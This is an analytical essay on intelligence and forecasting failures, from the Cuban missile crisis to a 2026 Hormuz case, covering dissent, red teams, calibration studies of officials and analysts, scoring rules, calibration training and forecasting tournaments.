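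**Independence** means that the challenger can disagree without the approval of the person whose judgment is under review. A team that works under a regional commander and reports on his command's assumptions has little independence. Outsiders have more, although Team B shows that they may all share the same opinion. Choosing members who disagree with one another would reduce that risk.

A government cannot order people to believe a minority view, but it can look for people who already hold it and assign them to argue for it. In September 2023 that would have meant asking the noncommissioned officer from Unit 8200 to present the case that Hamas was preparing an invasion, with time and staff to prepare it. An assigned devil's advocate could still be useful when nobody disagrees with the prevailing view.

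Finally, someone with authority needs a **duty to answer** dissents. An official can file a dissent without replying, and this is easier when many people receive it, because each can leave the reply to someone else. A useful answer would state the probability that the dissenter is right, the evidence that would change the official's mind, and the precautions worth taking in the meantime. The precautions matter most when the official rejects the argument. Someone who gave the invasion scenario a 2 percent chance could have disagreed with the dissenter and still reinforced the border.

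Israel's reforms since the attack address some of these conditions. The army says military intelligence now gives more prominence to minority assessments and less weight to reassuring indicators, according to Ynetnews' *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*. This is the army's own account, and giving minority assessments more prominence does not oblige anyone to reply to them. Giving less weight to reassuring evidence will also produce more false alarms, like the one that strengthened Zeira's position in 1973.

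Britain has considered the same remedy for civil emergencies. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that groupthink had weakened the advice ministers received. It recommended that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind their emergency plans. The UK government supported the use of red teams when it responded in January 2025.

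The recommendation would give red teams considerable independence, but it sets no deadline for officials to respond to their findings. The inquiry was stricter about emergency exercises, recommending that governments publish the findings within three months and, within six months, a plan setting out the steps they would take and who would take them.

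## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the six cases side by side, with a row for each of Israel's two wars.

| Case | Outcome ruled out, and by whom | Form | Main assumption | Dissent on record | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet missiles on the island (US agencies) | "Incompatible" with Soviet practice | Moscow saw the risks as Washington did | None, though the CIA's director disagreed | Analysis |
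| Israel, 1973 | An imminent attack (military intelligence) | Probability "low" | Egypt would wait for long-range aircraft | A lieutenant's two papers, which his superior held back | Analysis |
| Iran, 1978 | A revolution (CIA) | Flat denial | The Shah would use force if he had to | A proposed footnote to an estimate the agencies never finished | Analysis, with little interest from policymakers |
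| Iraq, 2002 | That Iraq had disarmed (US agencies) | "Baghdad has" the weapons | Gaps in the evidence meant concealment | On nuclear weapons, but not on chemical or biological stocks | Analysis; officials then dropped doubts in public |
| Britain, 2021 | Inflation near 10 percent (Bank of England) | Numerical range, with no figure for extremes | Price shocks would fade | None in the forecast; the chief economist warned publicly | Analysis, mainly the narrow range |
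| Israel, 2023 | A mass invasion from Gaza (military intelligence and commanders) | Plans for a much smaller raid | Hamas was deterred | Papers from the devil's advocate; an analyst's emails | Both |
| Hormuz, 2026 | A closure that came early or was hard to reverse (president and advisers) | The decision to attack | Iran would collapse, give way or hold back | Still classified; officials describe warnings | Mostly use |

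Only the Bank of England used numbers, and it gave none for the outcome that occurred. The others ruled outcomes out with an unqualified statement, a vague word or a decision. Somebody disagreed in every case, but somebody in a large organisation probably disagrees with correct forecasts too, and nobody looks for those people afterwards. The dissent is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems.

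### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that another actor weighs costs and risks as you would. Cuba and Hormuz are the clearest examples. In 1962 analysts thought Soviet leaders would see the danger as Washington saw it, and in 2025 Marco Rubio called closing the strait "economic suicide" for Iran. Iraq is a less obvious example, in which analysts found it hard to imagine a ruler who had given up his weapons but would not prove it to end sanctions.

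Israel's "Concept" of 1973 is a poor example of misreading an adversary, because it matched the reasoning of Egypt's own leaders until President Sadat changed his mind. The Bank of England was not forecasting an adversary's behavior.

The Hormuz case suggests asking what the other side expects to happen if it does nothing. This is more specific than the usual advice to think like the other side, which Kent's staff believed they were already doing. Suppose a government can take a gamble with a 20 percent chance of gaining 10 and an 80 percent chance of losing 10. The gamble loses 6 on average, so a government that would lose nothing by staying at peace should refuse it. If its leaders expect to lose 8 by doing nothing, the gamble is the better choice. They need not be reckless or irrational to take it, but an outsider who compares the gamble with peace will wrongly predict that they will refuse.

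### Past behaviour, and beliefs that evidence could not overturn

Forecasters relied on past behaviour in every case. Soviet leaders had never based such missiles abroad, the Shah had survived earlier unrest, Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons before, Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting, and Iran had left the strait open in 2025. The Bank based the width of its fan chart on its own past errors.

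Reliance on past behaviour appears in every failure, but it does not explain much, because successful forecasters rely on it too. It would count as a cause only if it were less common among forecasts that came true, which cannot be established from a handful of famous failures. Several of these cases stand out because the situation had changed in ways that weakened the precedent. Missiles in Cuba offered Moscow more than missiles in Poland, and Iran's leaders faced a far greater threat in 2026 than in 2025.

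Some assumptions were also very hard to disprove. Analysts could reconcile each peaceful week with the belief that the Shah would eventually use force, that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, or that Hamas was deterred. The assumption about Cuba was easier to test, and one set of photographs settled the question. The indicators that Devlin and Jervis recommended would have helped the Cuba analysts little, because they already knew what evidence they needed. The Bank could also check its forecast against a new inflation figure every month, and it raised the forecast repeatedly, though never by enough.

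### Agreed texts and committed leaders

When several agencies must sign one document, its drafters have a reason to remove points on which the agencies disagree. The Cuba estimate supports this explanation, since it did not mention the CIA director's doubts. The Iraq estimate supports it only in part, because the agencies included several dissents, though they made some of them hard to find.

Coordination between agencies does not explain the other cases well. The notorious sentence about Iran came from a CIA paper that other agencies did not have to approve. Israeli officers largely agreed about Hamas without having to produce a joint text. In 2026 the problem may have been too little coordination. Cohen and colleagues report that officials from the Energy and Treasury departments attended some of the planning meetings, but that their departments' forecasts were "secondary considerations".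 They also report that such forecasts were integral to the decision in earlier administrations.

Leaders' commitment to a plan explains Hormuz best. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes an Oval Office meeting days before the attack. President Trump asked Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, whether a full-scale attack was the right move. People familiar with the meeting, speaking anonymously after the war had gone badly, said she told him that Tehran would likely move to close the strait and that killing the supreme leader could produce a harder-line government. If their account is accurate, Trump received a forecast about the war he was considering, not just a description of what Iran's forces could do.

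Commitment also mattered in Iran in 1978, where American policymakers had relied heavily on the Shah, and perhaps in Israel in 2023, where the belief that Hamas was deterred suited government policy. In the Iraq case, it better explains why officials did not reopen the question than why analysts first believed Iraq had the weapons. It explains little about Cuba and has no obvious bearing on the Bank's forecast.

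A correct forecast can also fail without any such commitment. *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* (Gomez, 2025) cites a 1990 American estimate that correctly predicted Yugoslavia would break up violently. The estimate had no apparent effect on policy, and policymakers still seemed surprised when the violence began.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm costs money and makes the next warning less persuasive. David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, lost credibility after his false alarm in spring 1973. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), relying on the scholar Michael Handel, reports that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. When he was right that October, he could not persuade his colleagues.

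One false alarm should not make listeners much less inclined to believe the next warning. Suppose they think a man who warns of war is equally likely to be a good judge, whose warnings come true half the time, or a poor one, whose warnings come true a tenth of the time. His first warning should lead them to put the chance of war at 30 percent. If no war follows, they should trust him less, but his second warning should still lead them to put the chance at 24 percent.

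Even sound decisions can produce many false alarms. If a government would lose twenty times the cost of mobilising when an attack caught it unprepared, it should mobilise at a 5 percent chance of attack. Nineteen in twenty alarms raised at that threshold will be false. Few commanders could keep their posts with such a record, even if every decision had been correct.

People who never raise the alarm have the opposite advantage. Betts repeats a story, probably too good to be true, about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues came to him with fears of war, and he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If each of those 47 years counts as one forecast, his Brier score is 0.043, which looks excellent. Someone who forecast a 4 percent chance of war every year, the true frequency, would score 0.041, hardly any better. Only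 the logarithmic score, which is infinite for him, heavily penalizes him for ruling out both world wars.

False alarms had a similar effect before the Cuban crisis, when analysts had seen hundreds of mistaken missile reports, and before the Iranian revolution, when some experts had predicted the Shah's fall too early. Iraq is the exception, because the memory of an earlier miss pushed analysts towards a false alarm.

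### Afghanistan and Ukraine: learning from the last failure

Two American forecasts, made six months apart, show how hard it is to learn from such an error. Both were about how long a friendly government would survive an attack.

In 2021 officials repeatedly told Congress that the Afghan government would last six months to a year after American troops left. Kabul fell on 15 August, about two weeks before the withdrawal ended. In February 2022 officials told Congress that Kyiv would fall within three or four days of a Russian invasion and that the war would last two weeks. Russia invaded on 24 February and failed to take the city. Senator Angus King recited these forecasts at a hearing on 10 May 2022, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Worldwide Threats* (2025).

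The forecasts were right about some things. Gomez argues that Kabul's fall was no surprise, because there had been many warnings that the government would probably collapse soon after the Americans left. He notes that even the Taliban did not expect it to happen so fast. But the date mattered a great deal to anyone planning an evacuation. American agencies also correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March that Russia had followed the plan her analysts expected, according to CQ Congressional Transcripts' *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2022). She added that Moscow too had underestimated Ukrainian resistance.

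King thought the agencies had missed the same thing both times, the soldiers' will to fight. The Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022) reported that Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called that "a bad assessment on my part". In May he told King that no assessment by the agencies as a whole had said the Ukrainians lacked the will, and that those assessments had concerned their capacity to resist a much larger force. Both statements can be true, but the second is a weak defence, because a forecaster who leaves out the will to fight is in effect assuming that it makes no difference.

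There are two plausible explanations for the pair of errors. The Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight* suggests that analysts were embarrassed by their optimism about Afghanistan and wary of backing another underdog. If so, they corrected the direction of their last error when they should have become less confident. The simpler explanation is that they learned nothing from Afghanistan and used the same method again. Afghan government forces numbered 300,000 on paper against some 75,000 Taliban, while Ukraine faced a larger and better-armed invader. Anyone who mainly counted troops and weapons would have been too optimistic about the Afghan government and too pessimistic about Ukraine. Berrier's emphasis on the balance of forces favours this explanation. An estimate of Ukraine's chances made before Kabul fell in August 2021 would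 help to decide between the two.

The forecast about Kyiv had consequences. According to the Examiner, officials hesitated to send Ukraine advanced weapons because they feared Russia would capture them, as the Taliban had captured American equipment. King told the hearing that a better forecast would have let the United States help sooner.

Haines had the National Intelligence Council review how the agencies judge will and capacity to fight. Berrier said his agency had missed the Russian army's lack of trained sergeants and leadership training, and was changing how it evaluated foreign armies. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence who had spoken to the council's working group, said in mid-2022 that its members were "not having a lot of success". He doubted that anyone could reliably judge will to fight in advance. In 2014, he had admitted that the agencies failed to predict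 the will to fight of Islamic State, whose fighters had routed a larger Iraqi army (*No End to National Security Surprises*, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2024).

In February 2026 the council judged that Iran's government would probably survive an attack, and that judgment has held up so far. This is weak evidence that the method improved, because it is one success on a somewhat different question.

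### Signals and noise

*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of surprise by the RAND Corporation researcher Roberta Wohlstetter, asks how Japan could have surprised the United States in December 1941 when American officials had so much information. She answers by distinguishing signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, which is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Officials had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, according to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, but they also had intelligence that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had lowered their guard, and they struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

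False reports can hide true ones even when analysts receive every true report. Suppose an intelligence service receives about 200 false reports of missiles in an ordinary year, and a real deployment would add ten true ones. If the false reports are independent, their number will vary by about 14 from year to year by chance, so ten more will not stand out. Analysts have to look for details that a mistaken witness would be unlikely to report. In 1962, the analysts working on Cuba found such details in two sightings. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the weeks before the two crises.

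The distinction between signals and noise is less useful for some of the other cases. In Iran the protests were public, and the difficulty was judging what they meant. In Iraq analysts had no hidden signal to find, and they mistook noise, such as Curveball's stories, for one. Trump seems to have received a plain warning about Hormuz. Even where the distinction is useful, nobody can sort the reports into signals and noise with certainty until the event has happened.

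Wohlstetter held that warning cannot be separated from decision, so the problem was not only one of sorting. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in his foreword to her book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He wrote that surprise includes dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", and people's inability to act until they are sure, by which time it is usually too late. The first point describes the Cuba analysts well, who were relying on flights that officials had stopped.

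### Why Betts thinks failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic, arguing that reorganising the agencies cannot prevent major failures because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and reforms decay. He wrote that most proposed remedies either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

The cases supply examples of most of these costs:

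- Worst-case analysis reduces the risk of a missed attack but produces false alarms, as it did in British assessments of Iraq's weapons.
- If rival experts argue in front of a leader who is not an expert, the leader may be unable to tell who is right. Betts adds that giving every side equal resources strengthens the bad arguments along with the good ones. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how hard it is to referee.
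- A permanent devil's advocate becomes predictable, and readers discount it.

Betts also describes two failures that seem to require opposite remedies. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Before the war of October 1973, warning signs were set aside because they contradicted finished analysis that played down the danger. Sending leaders more raw reports would have helped in 1973 but done harm in 1974. Officials also have limited time to read. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, a position he held briefly, Betts could not read all the analysis relevant to his work.

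After the 1973 war, critics proposed six reforms in Israel, including a central evaluation unit and more independence for civilian intelligence. Betts's most telling evidence is that the United States already had or had once tried something like each of them, and American intelligence had still missed the war. This was not quite an independent test, because the American analysts had relied partly on Israeli ones. By 2023, Israel's devil's advocate office had shrunk and lost its standing, the kind of decay Betts described.

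Betts also wrote that major failures are due mainly to leaders' psychology and less to analysts who overlook evidence. The table at the start of this section gives that claim little support, since the analysts were wrong in most rows. But it cannot refute the claim either, because five of the seven rows were included because an official forecast turned out to be wrong.

Calling failures "inevitable" can mean that some will always occur or that nobody can make them rarer. The first claim is almost certainly true, since some events happen even when perfectly calibrated forecasters give them a 5 percent chance. The second is much less clear, because a remedy can have drawbacks and still be worth adopting, and some improvements reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, as the U-2 photographs did in Cuba. Betts was writing about reforms to analysis and communication, so his argument mostly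 doesn't cover better collection of evidence.

### Improving confidence where prediction is impossible

The main reply to Betts is that forecasters can state their confidence more accurately even when they cannot predict the outcome any better. Jervis concluded this about both Iran and Iraq. Wohlstetter similarly ended her book by writing that "we have to accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it."

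Gomez argues that intelligence agencies should not be expected to predict events at all. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989 after an East German official made confused remarks at a press conference, and no analyst could have foreseen that. This is a strong argument against asking analysts for a date. But an analyst could still estimate the chance that the border would open within a year, and a reader could use that estimate without knowing what would trigger the opening.

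The forecast about Kyiv shows how a change in confidence could improve a decision. Suppose an analyst thinks the city has a 90 percent chance of falling quickly if its defenders fight poorly and a 20 percent chance if they fight hard, and has no idea which they will do. The right forecast is then the average, 55 percent. Suppose also that sending weapons loses one unit of value if Russia captures them and gains four if Ukraine holds out. Sending them makes sense whenever Ukraine's chance of holding out is above 20 percent. An analyst who assumes the defenders will fight poorly puts that chance at 10 percent and would advise against sending weapons. Another analyst, who knows no more about Ukrainian morale but admits the uncertainty, puts it at 45 percent and would advise sending them.

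Clapper himself advised agencies to "heavily caveat" such judgments, and said that once fighting starts "all bets are off". The first part is sensible, but the second, taken literally, would leave a president with nothing to act on. A forecast of 55 percent expresses just as much uncertainty and still distinguishes Ukraine from a country with almost no chance. If agencies attached caveats to every judgment, the caveats would soon be as uninformative as the objections of an official who always dissents.

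Well-calibrated forecasters can also miss an outcome they didn't ask about. Israeli commanders in 2023 were planning for a raid by several dozen men, and they would have learned little about the chance of an invasion by thousands from a careful estimate of the probability of that raid.

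## How well calibrated officials are, and what training and scoring change

Researchers have scored thousands of ordinary official judgments. In one of the two largest public collections, officials who answered surveys were far too confident, while in the other, Canadian analysts who wrote intelligence reports were slightly too cautious.

### Survey answers from 1,894 officials

Between 2015 and 2023 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and in most classes over 90 percent took part. As Friedman (2025) explains in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, each of them estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In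 all, 1,894 officials made 63,130 judgments. (The subtotals in his notes do not quite add up to that figure, but the gap is under 2 percent.)

When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time, and when they gave it a 10 percent chance, it was true 32 percent of the time. The table compares the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, and with 775 people recruited online. The online group took the same survey as one class of officials, but the volunteers forecast different events.

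| Stated probability | True, officials | True, Good Judgment Project | True, online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.250, and about two-thirds of the officials did worse. They had some knowledge, since they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Answering 90 percent on statements that are true 57 percent of the time gives an average score of 0.354. If the officials had answered 57 percent, they would have scored 0.245 on those statements. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain on every question.

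They also gave 6,835 answers of 0 or 100 percent, which rule out one outcome entirely, and more than a quarter of those answers were wrong.

These were quick, low-stakes classroom answers, mostly about current facts. Friedman treats them as a measure of intuition rather than considered official judgment. A colonel guessing how many countries had joined China's Belt and Road Initiative, for example, could not consult files or colleagues. The data from the colleges also included 2,546 judgments about future events. Officials were even more overconfident on those, though this may be because the questions were harder.

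The result also held when some officials used the standard American probability words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. Statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time, although that phrase means at most 5 percent on the current American scale.

### A bias towards believing the statement

The officials erred more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Their 90 percent answers were 33 points too high, while their 10 percent answers were 22 points too low. The wording of the questions could have caused this, so Friedman tested it by reversing them. For example, half of a class might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly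 less if a tie is possible.

Across 280 questions, the probabilities officials gave to a statement and its opposite added up to 110 percent on average, and the total was above 100 percent for 244 of the questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than false, or that they tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them.

This bias fits the Iraq estimate better than the other cases. An analyst who asks whether Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme will tend to give a slightly higher probability of rebuilding than one who asks whether Iraq has abandoned it. But the effect is only about five points on each version of a question, far too small to explain the estimate's near-certainty in 2002. Friedman's remedy is to divide 100 percent among all the explanations. For the aluminium tubes, that would have meant giving separate probabilities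 to centrifuges, rockets and any other use.

### Canadian intelligence reports

Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government assessment unit, had his analysts record a number for each probability word, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10. His co-author David Mandel, a defence scientist, explained in Policy Options that readers of the finished reports saw only the words.

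Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Always giving the overall frequency of the events as the forecast would have scored 0.240. Of the forecasts, 94 percent were on the correct side of 50 percent, excluding those at exactly 50 percent.

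The analysts erred mainly through underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Most research finds, by contrast, that people usually become overconfident on hard questions.

These Canadian analysts also did much better than the academics and commentators in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Their forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best of Tetlock's forecasters. The two groups answered different questions, so this does not prove that the analysts were more skilled. Analysts largely choose which forecasts to put in a report, and some are fairly safe. One published example predicts that "intense distrust" between a country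 and an armed group will almost certainly keep them from forming a stronger alliance.

Mandel and Barnes could not score every forecast, because about 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might" that had no assigned probability, and about a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome. When they treated the vague forecasts as 50 percent, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. Their larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covered 3,622 forecasts. They again found good calibration and underconfidence among the 2,013 they could score, but the other 1,609, or 44 percent, were too imprecise to score.

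### American estimates and reports

Results from the United States are more mixed. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966. Friedman summarises the result by saying that the judgments were overconfident at first and improved later, and Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures. The record is encouraging, but the same estimating system misjudged the missiles in Cuba midway through that period.

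*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) scored 144 forecasts from ten publications, including the public parts of two National Intelligence Estimates. The forecasts were reasonably calibrated and only slightly overconfident, though the researchers had expected to find that analysts were under an illusion about their own accuracy. Readers thought the text gave 34 events about an 80 percent chance, and 28 of them happened.

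A later test of classified reports had worse results. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and inferred a probability for each forecast from the text. Stastny and Lehner compared these probabilities with prices on a classified prediction market, where intelligence staff used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. A share's price served as the crowd's probability for that event.

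| Probability band | Events that happened, reports | Events that happened, market |
|---|---|---|
| Around 10% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| Around 30% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| Around 50% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Around 70% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| Around 90% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome and the reports' were 42. Both sets of probabilities were too high overall, similar to the error Friedman's officials made when they believed false statements. About 18 of the 99 events occurred, so a constant forecast of 18 percent would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than either, though nobody knew that rate in advance. In the lowest band, the reports understated the danger, but this is weak evidence, because if each of 19 events had a 10 percent chance, four or more would still happen about one time in nine.

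In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) disputes that the market beat the reports. Before reading each report, the five analysts had written down their own forecasts. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, although each analyst had worked alone. The probabilities they then inferred from the reports scored 0.252 and were strongly correlated with their own forecasts. Mandel argues that the analysts could not put their own opinions aside, so the inferred probabilities are weak evidence of how accurate the reports were.

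His criticism weakens the case for the market, since five people working separately did as well as the market, but it is less clear that it vindicates the reports. The readers' own forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities they inferred from the reports, so mixing in their opinions should have made the reports look better. Mandel replies that trying to suppress an opinion adds errors of its own. But the readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. For 22 of the 83 questions that more than one person answered, their inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 percentage points, which is a serious fault in a report regardless of what it was intended to convey.

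### How overconfident people can write cautious reports

Individual officials can be overconfident even if their organisation's reports are not. Suppose an analyst gives a 95 percent probability to events that happen 85 percent of the time, and a manager who fears embarrassment has the analyst lower the figure to 75 percent. The finished report is then ten points too cautious, even though the analyst was ten points too confident.

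Mandel and Barnes favour an explanation of this kind. The analysts they studied had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers, and were most cautious on important questions, where a mistake would hurt most. Friedman likewise suggests that organisations may correct, and sometimes overcorrect, their members' overconfidence.

Review by colleagues does not always have this effect. If everyone in the group already agrees, discussion can make them more certain, as it probably did in the American agencies before the Iraq war. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by scoring both the probabilities analysts held privately before review and the ones published afterwards.

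The difference may also come from the tasks. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they had studied for years, while the officials Friedman surveyed answered whatever questions were on the survey. A later Canadian experiment supports this explanation. Its 70 analysts answered general knowledge questions individually and were overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another, so the same people can err in either direction even when no manager is involved.

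### What the scores leave out

Neither Friedman's survey nor the Canadian record shows how well officials judge rare, very high-stakes events such as a surprise attack. The survey had no stakes, and the Canadian forecasts were mostly about events that were not rare, since the figure of 0.240 implies that either 40 or 60 percent of them occurred.

A few badly wrong forecasts would also barely change the overall score in a record of that size. Suppose 15 of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts had concerned surprise attacks, the analysts had given each a 1 percent chance, and three attacks had happened. If the analysts had instead given each a 20 percent chance, matching the actual rate, the Brier score for the whole record would have improved by less than 0.0004.

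Evidence about extreme forecasts is limited. In the follow-up study, forecasts of 5 percent or less and 95 percent or more were no worse calibrated than the others, but they were worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. Canadian analysts were generally cautious, yet they expressed complete certainty in 159 of an early set of 560 forecasts cited by Lehner and colleagues.

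### Numbers in place of words

Writing "20 percent" instead of "unlikely" helps the reader more than it helps the analyst. The officials Friedman studied were overconfident with both words and numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, review about ten years of the Canadian research and find that the forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers. But much of that accuracy is lost if readers interpret the words in their own way, so Mandel and Irwin recommend printing the numbers.

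Friedman, Baker and colleagues record the objection that numbers make a subjective judgment look rigorous. They also present evidence that finer distinctions improve accuracy, but a minister might still trust "70 percent" more than the evidence behind it deserves. A separate sentence on the quality of that evidence, which the American standards already require, would reduce this risk. The Canadian arrangement of recording numbers privately is a weaker compromise, because the agency can score its forecasts but its readers still have to guess the probabilities.

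### Objections to keeping score

An agency that does not record outcomes has to rely on its analysts' memories, which are unreliable. In Tetlock's research, experts remembered giving probabilities 10 to 15 points closer to what had happened than the ones they actually gave. Still, many analysts told Lehner and colleagues that scoring was impossible or undesirable.

| Objection | Reply from Lehner and colleagues |
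|---|---|
| The wording is too vague to score | Ask several readers what probability it implies; if they disagree widely, the forecast was close to meaningless |
| Nobody can be sure what happened | Use experts who have not seen the forecast, and accept some errors as long as they favour neither side |
| A warning may prevent the event | Score forecasts that influenced policy separately and see whether the results differ |
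| Useful warnings come before an event is likely | State a low probability; the forecasts are well calibrated if most such events do not happen |
| Good analysis can lead to a wrong forecast | Review single cases for their reasoning, and use scores only for large collections |

The replies are mostly convincing. The weakest is the one about warnings that prevent the events they predict. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of this effect in their data, but eight of the ten publications they studied came from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's, whose forecasts probably changed few government decisions. Outsiders might also be unable to tell which events an agency's warnings had prevented.

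Some analysts also say that reports should help policymakers understand a situation, and that forecasts are secondary. Stastny and Lehner found modest support for this. In 37 instances, a reader's forecast moved away from the probability implied by the report they had just read, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate. The reports apparently contained useful evidence even where their conclusions were poor.

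Scoring works slowly for rare events. Suppose an agency gives each of 50 possible wars a 2 percent chance, and one breaks out, as a well-calibrated agency should expect. If the true chance had been 6 percent each time, there would still be a 19 percent chance of seeing one war or none. An agency could take many years to collect 50 such forecasts.

There is also little evidence that keeping score improves forecasts. Miller's findings suggest that analysts learn from errors, but other things changed in those years, including the use of spy satellites. Barnes's division tracked its results and was accurate, but it had other standards of rigour, and nobody compared it with a similar division that kept no score. In laboratory studies, telling people the right answers has had inconsistent effects. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites experiments in which neither this feedback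 nor rewarding people by a scoring rule improved their calibration.

### Correcting the figures afterwards

Once an agency knows its usual error, it can adjust its forecasts before publishing them. Mandel and Barnes tried this on the Canadian data by making every forecast more extreme. They changed 75 percent to 90, 25 to 10, 90 to 100 and 10 to zero. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.6.

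The last two changes are a bad idea for an agency that worries about ruling things out. The adjustment formula turns 10 percent into 0.8 percent, which is then rounded to zero, the nearest value on the division's scale. If an analyst wrote that a war had a 1 in 10 chance, the reader would see that it had none. The Brier score barely penalizes that, but a planner who believed it would make no preparations. Adding a value of 1 percent to the scale would avoid the zero and keep most of the adjustment's benefit.

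Friedman recommends the opposite adjustment, advising officials to treat their own 90 percent estimates as closer to 60 percent and their 10 percent estimates as closer to 40. This is good advice for the people in his survey, but in Barnes's division it would have discarded much of the information in the analysts' forecasts. An agency therefore has to measure the calibration of its own forecasts before correcting them. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies against copying their adjustment.

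### Calibration training

Friedman tested training that took about two minutes. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not get the training, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stating less certainty accounted for 91 percent of the improvement.

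That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always says 50 percent. They answered the questions immediately after reading the advice, so the experiment did not test whether they would remember it a month later. Friedman calls for repeated surveys to find out.

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) evaluated a commercial three-to-four-hour course with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course gives people repeated tests with feedback and teaches two main exercises. In the first, they choose between betting on their answer and betting on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, their confidence is too high. In the second, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

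The analysts took tests about city populations before and after the course. When asked for a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure, they gave ranges that were too narrow before the course and much better after it, an improvement of about one standard deviation. When asked whether a statement was true and how sure they were, they were underconfident before the course and even more underconfident after it.

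Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence and did not teach them to recognise when they were right. People who improved most on one task did not improve most on the other, which supports that conclusion. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within days. Still, if an agency's reports resemble the Canadian ones, such a course could make them less useful.

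The evidence for the Good Judgment Project's training is stronger. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of online instruction in avoiding common biases. Friedman reports that they forecast world events significantly better than volunteers without the training, and that the gains lasted. But the volunteers wanted to forecast and practised often, so a compulsory class at an agency may not produce the same result.

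### Tournaments and prediction markets

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for clearly defined events, and organisers score every forecast. The Good Judgment Project recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts, and used the scores to identify a small group of unusually accurate "superforecasters". Tournaments reward accuracy instead of rank or persuasiveness, and they show whose forecasts deserve more weight. They work less well for questions that nobody can define precisely or settle soon.

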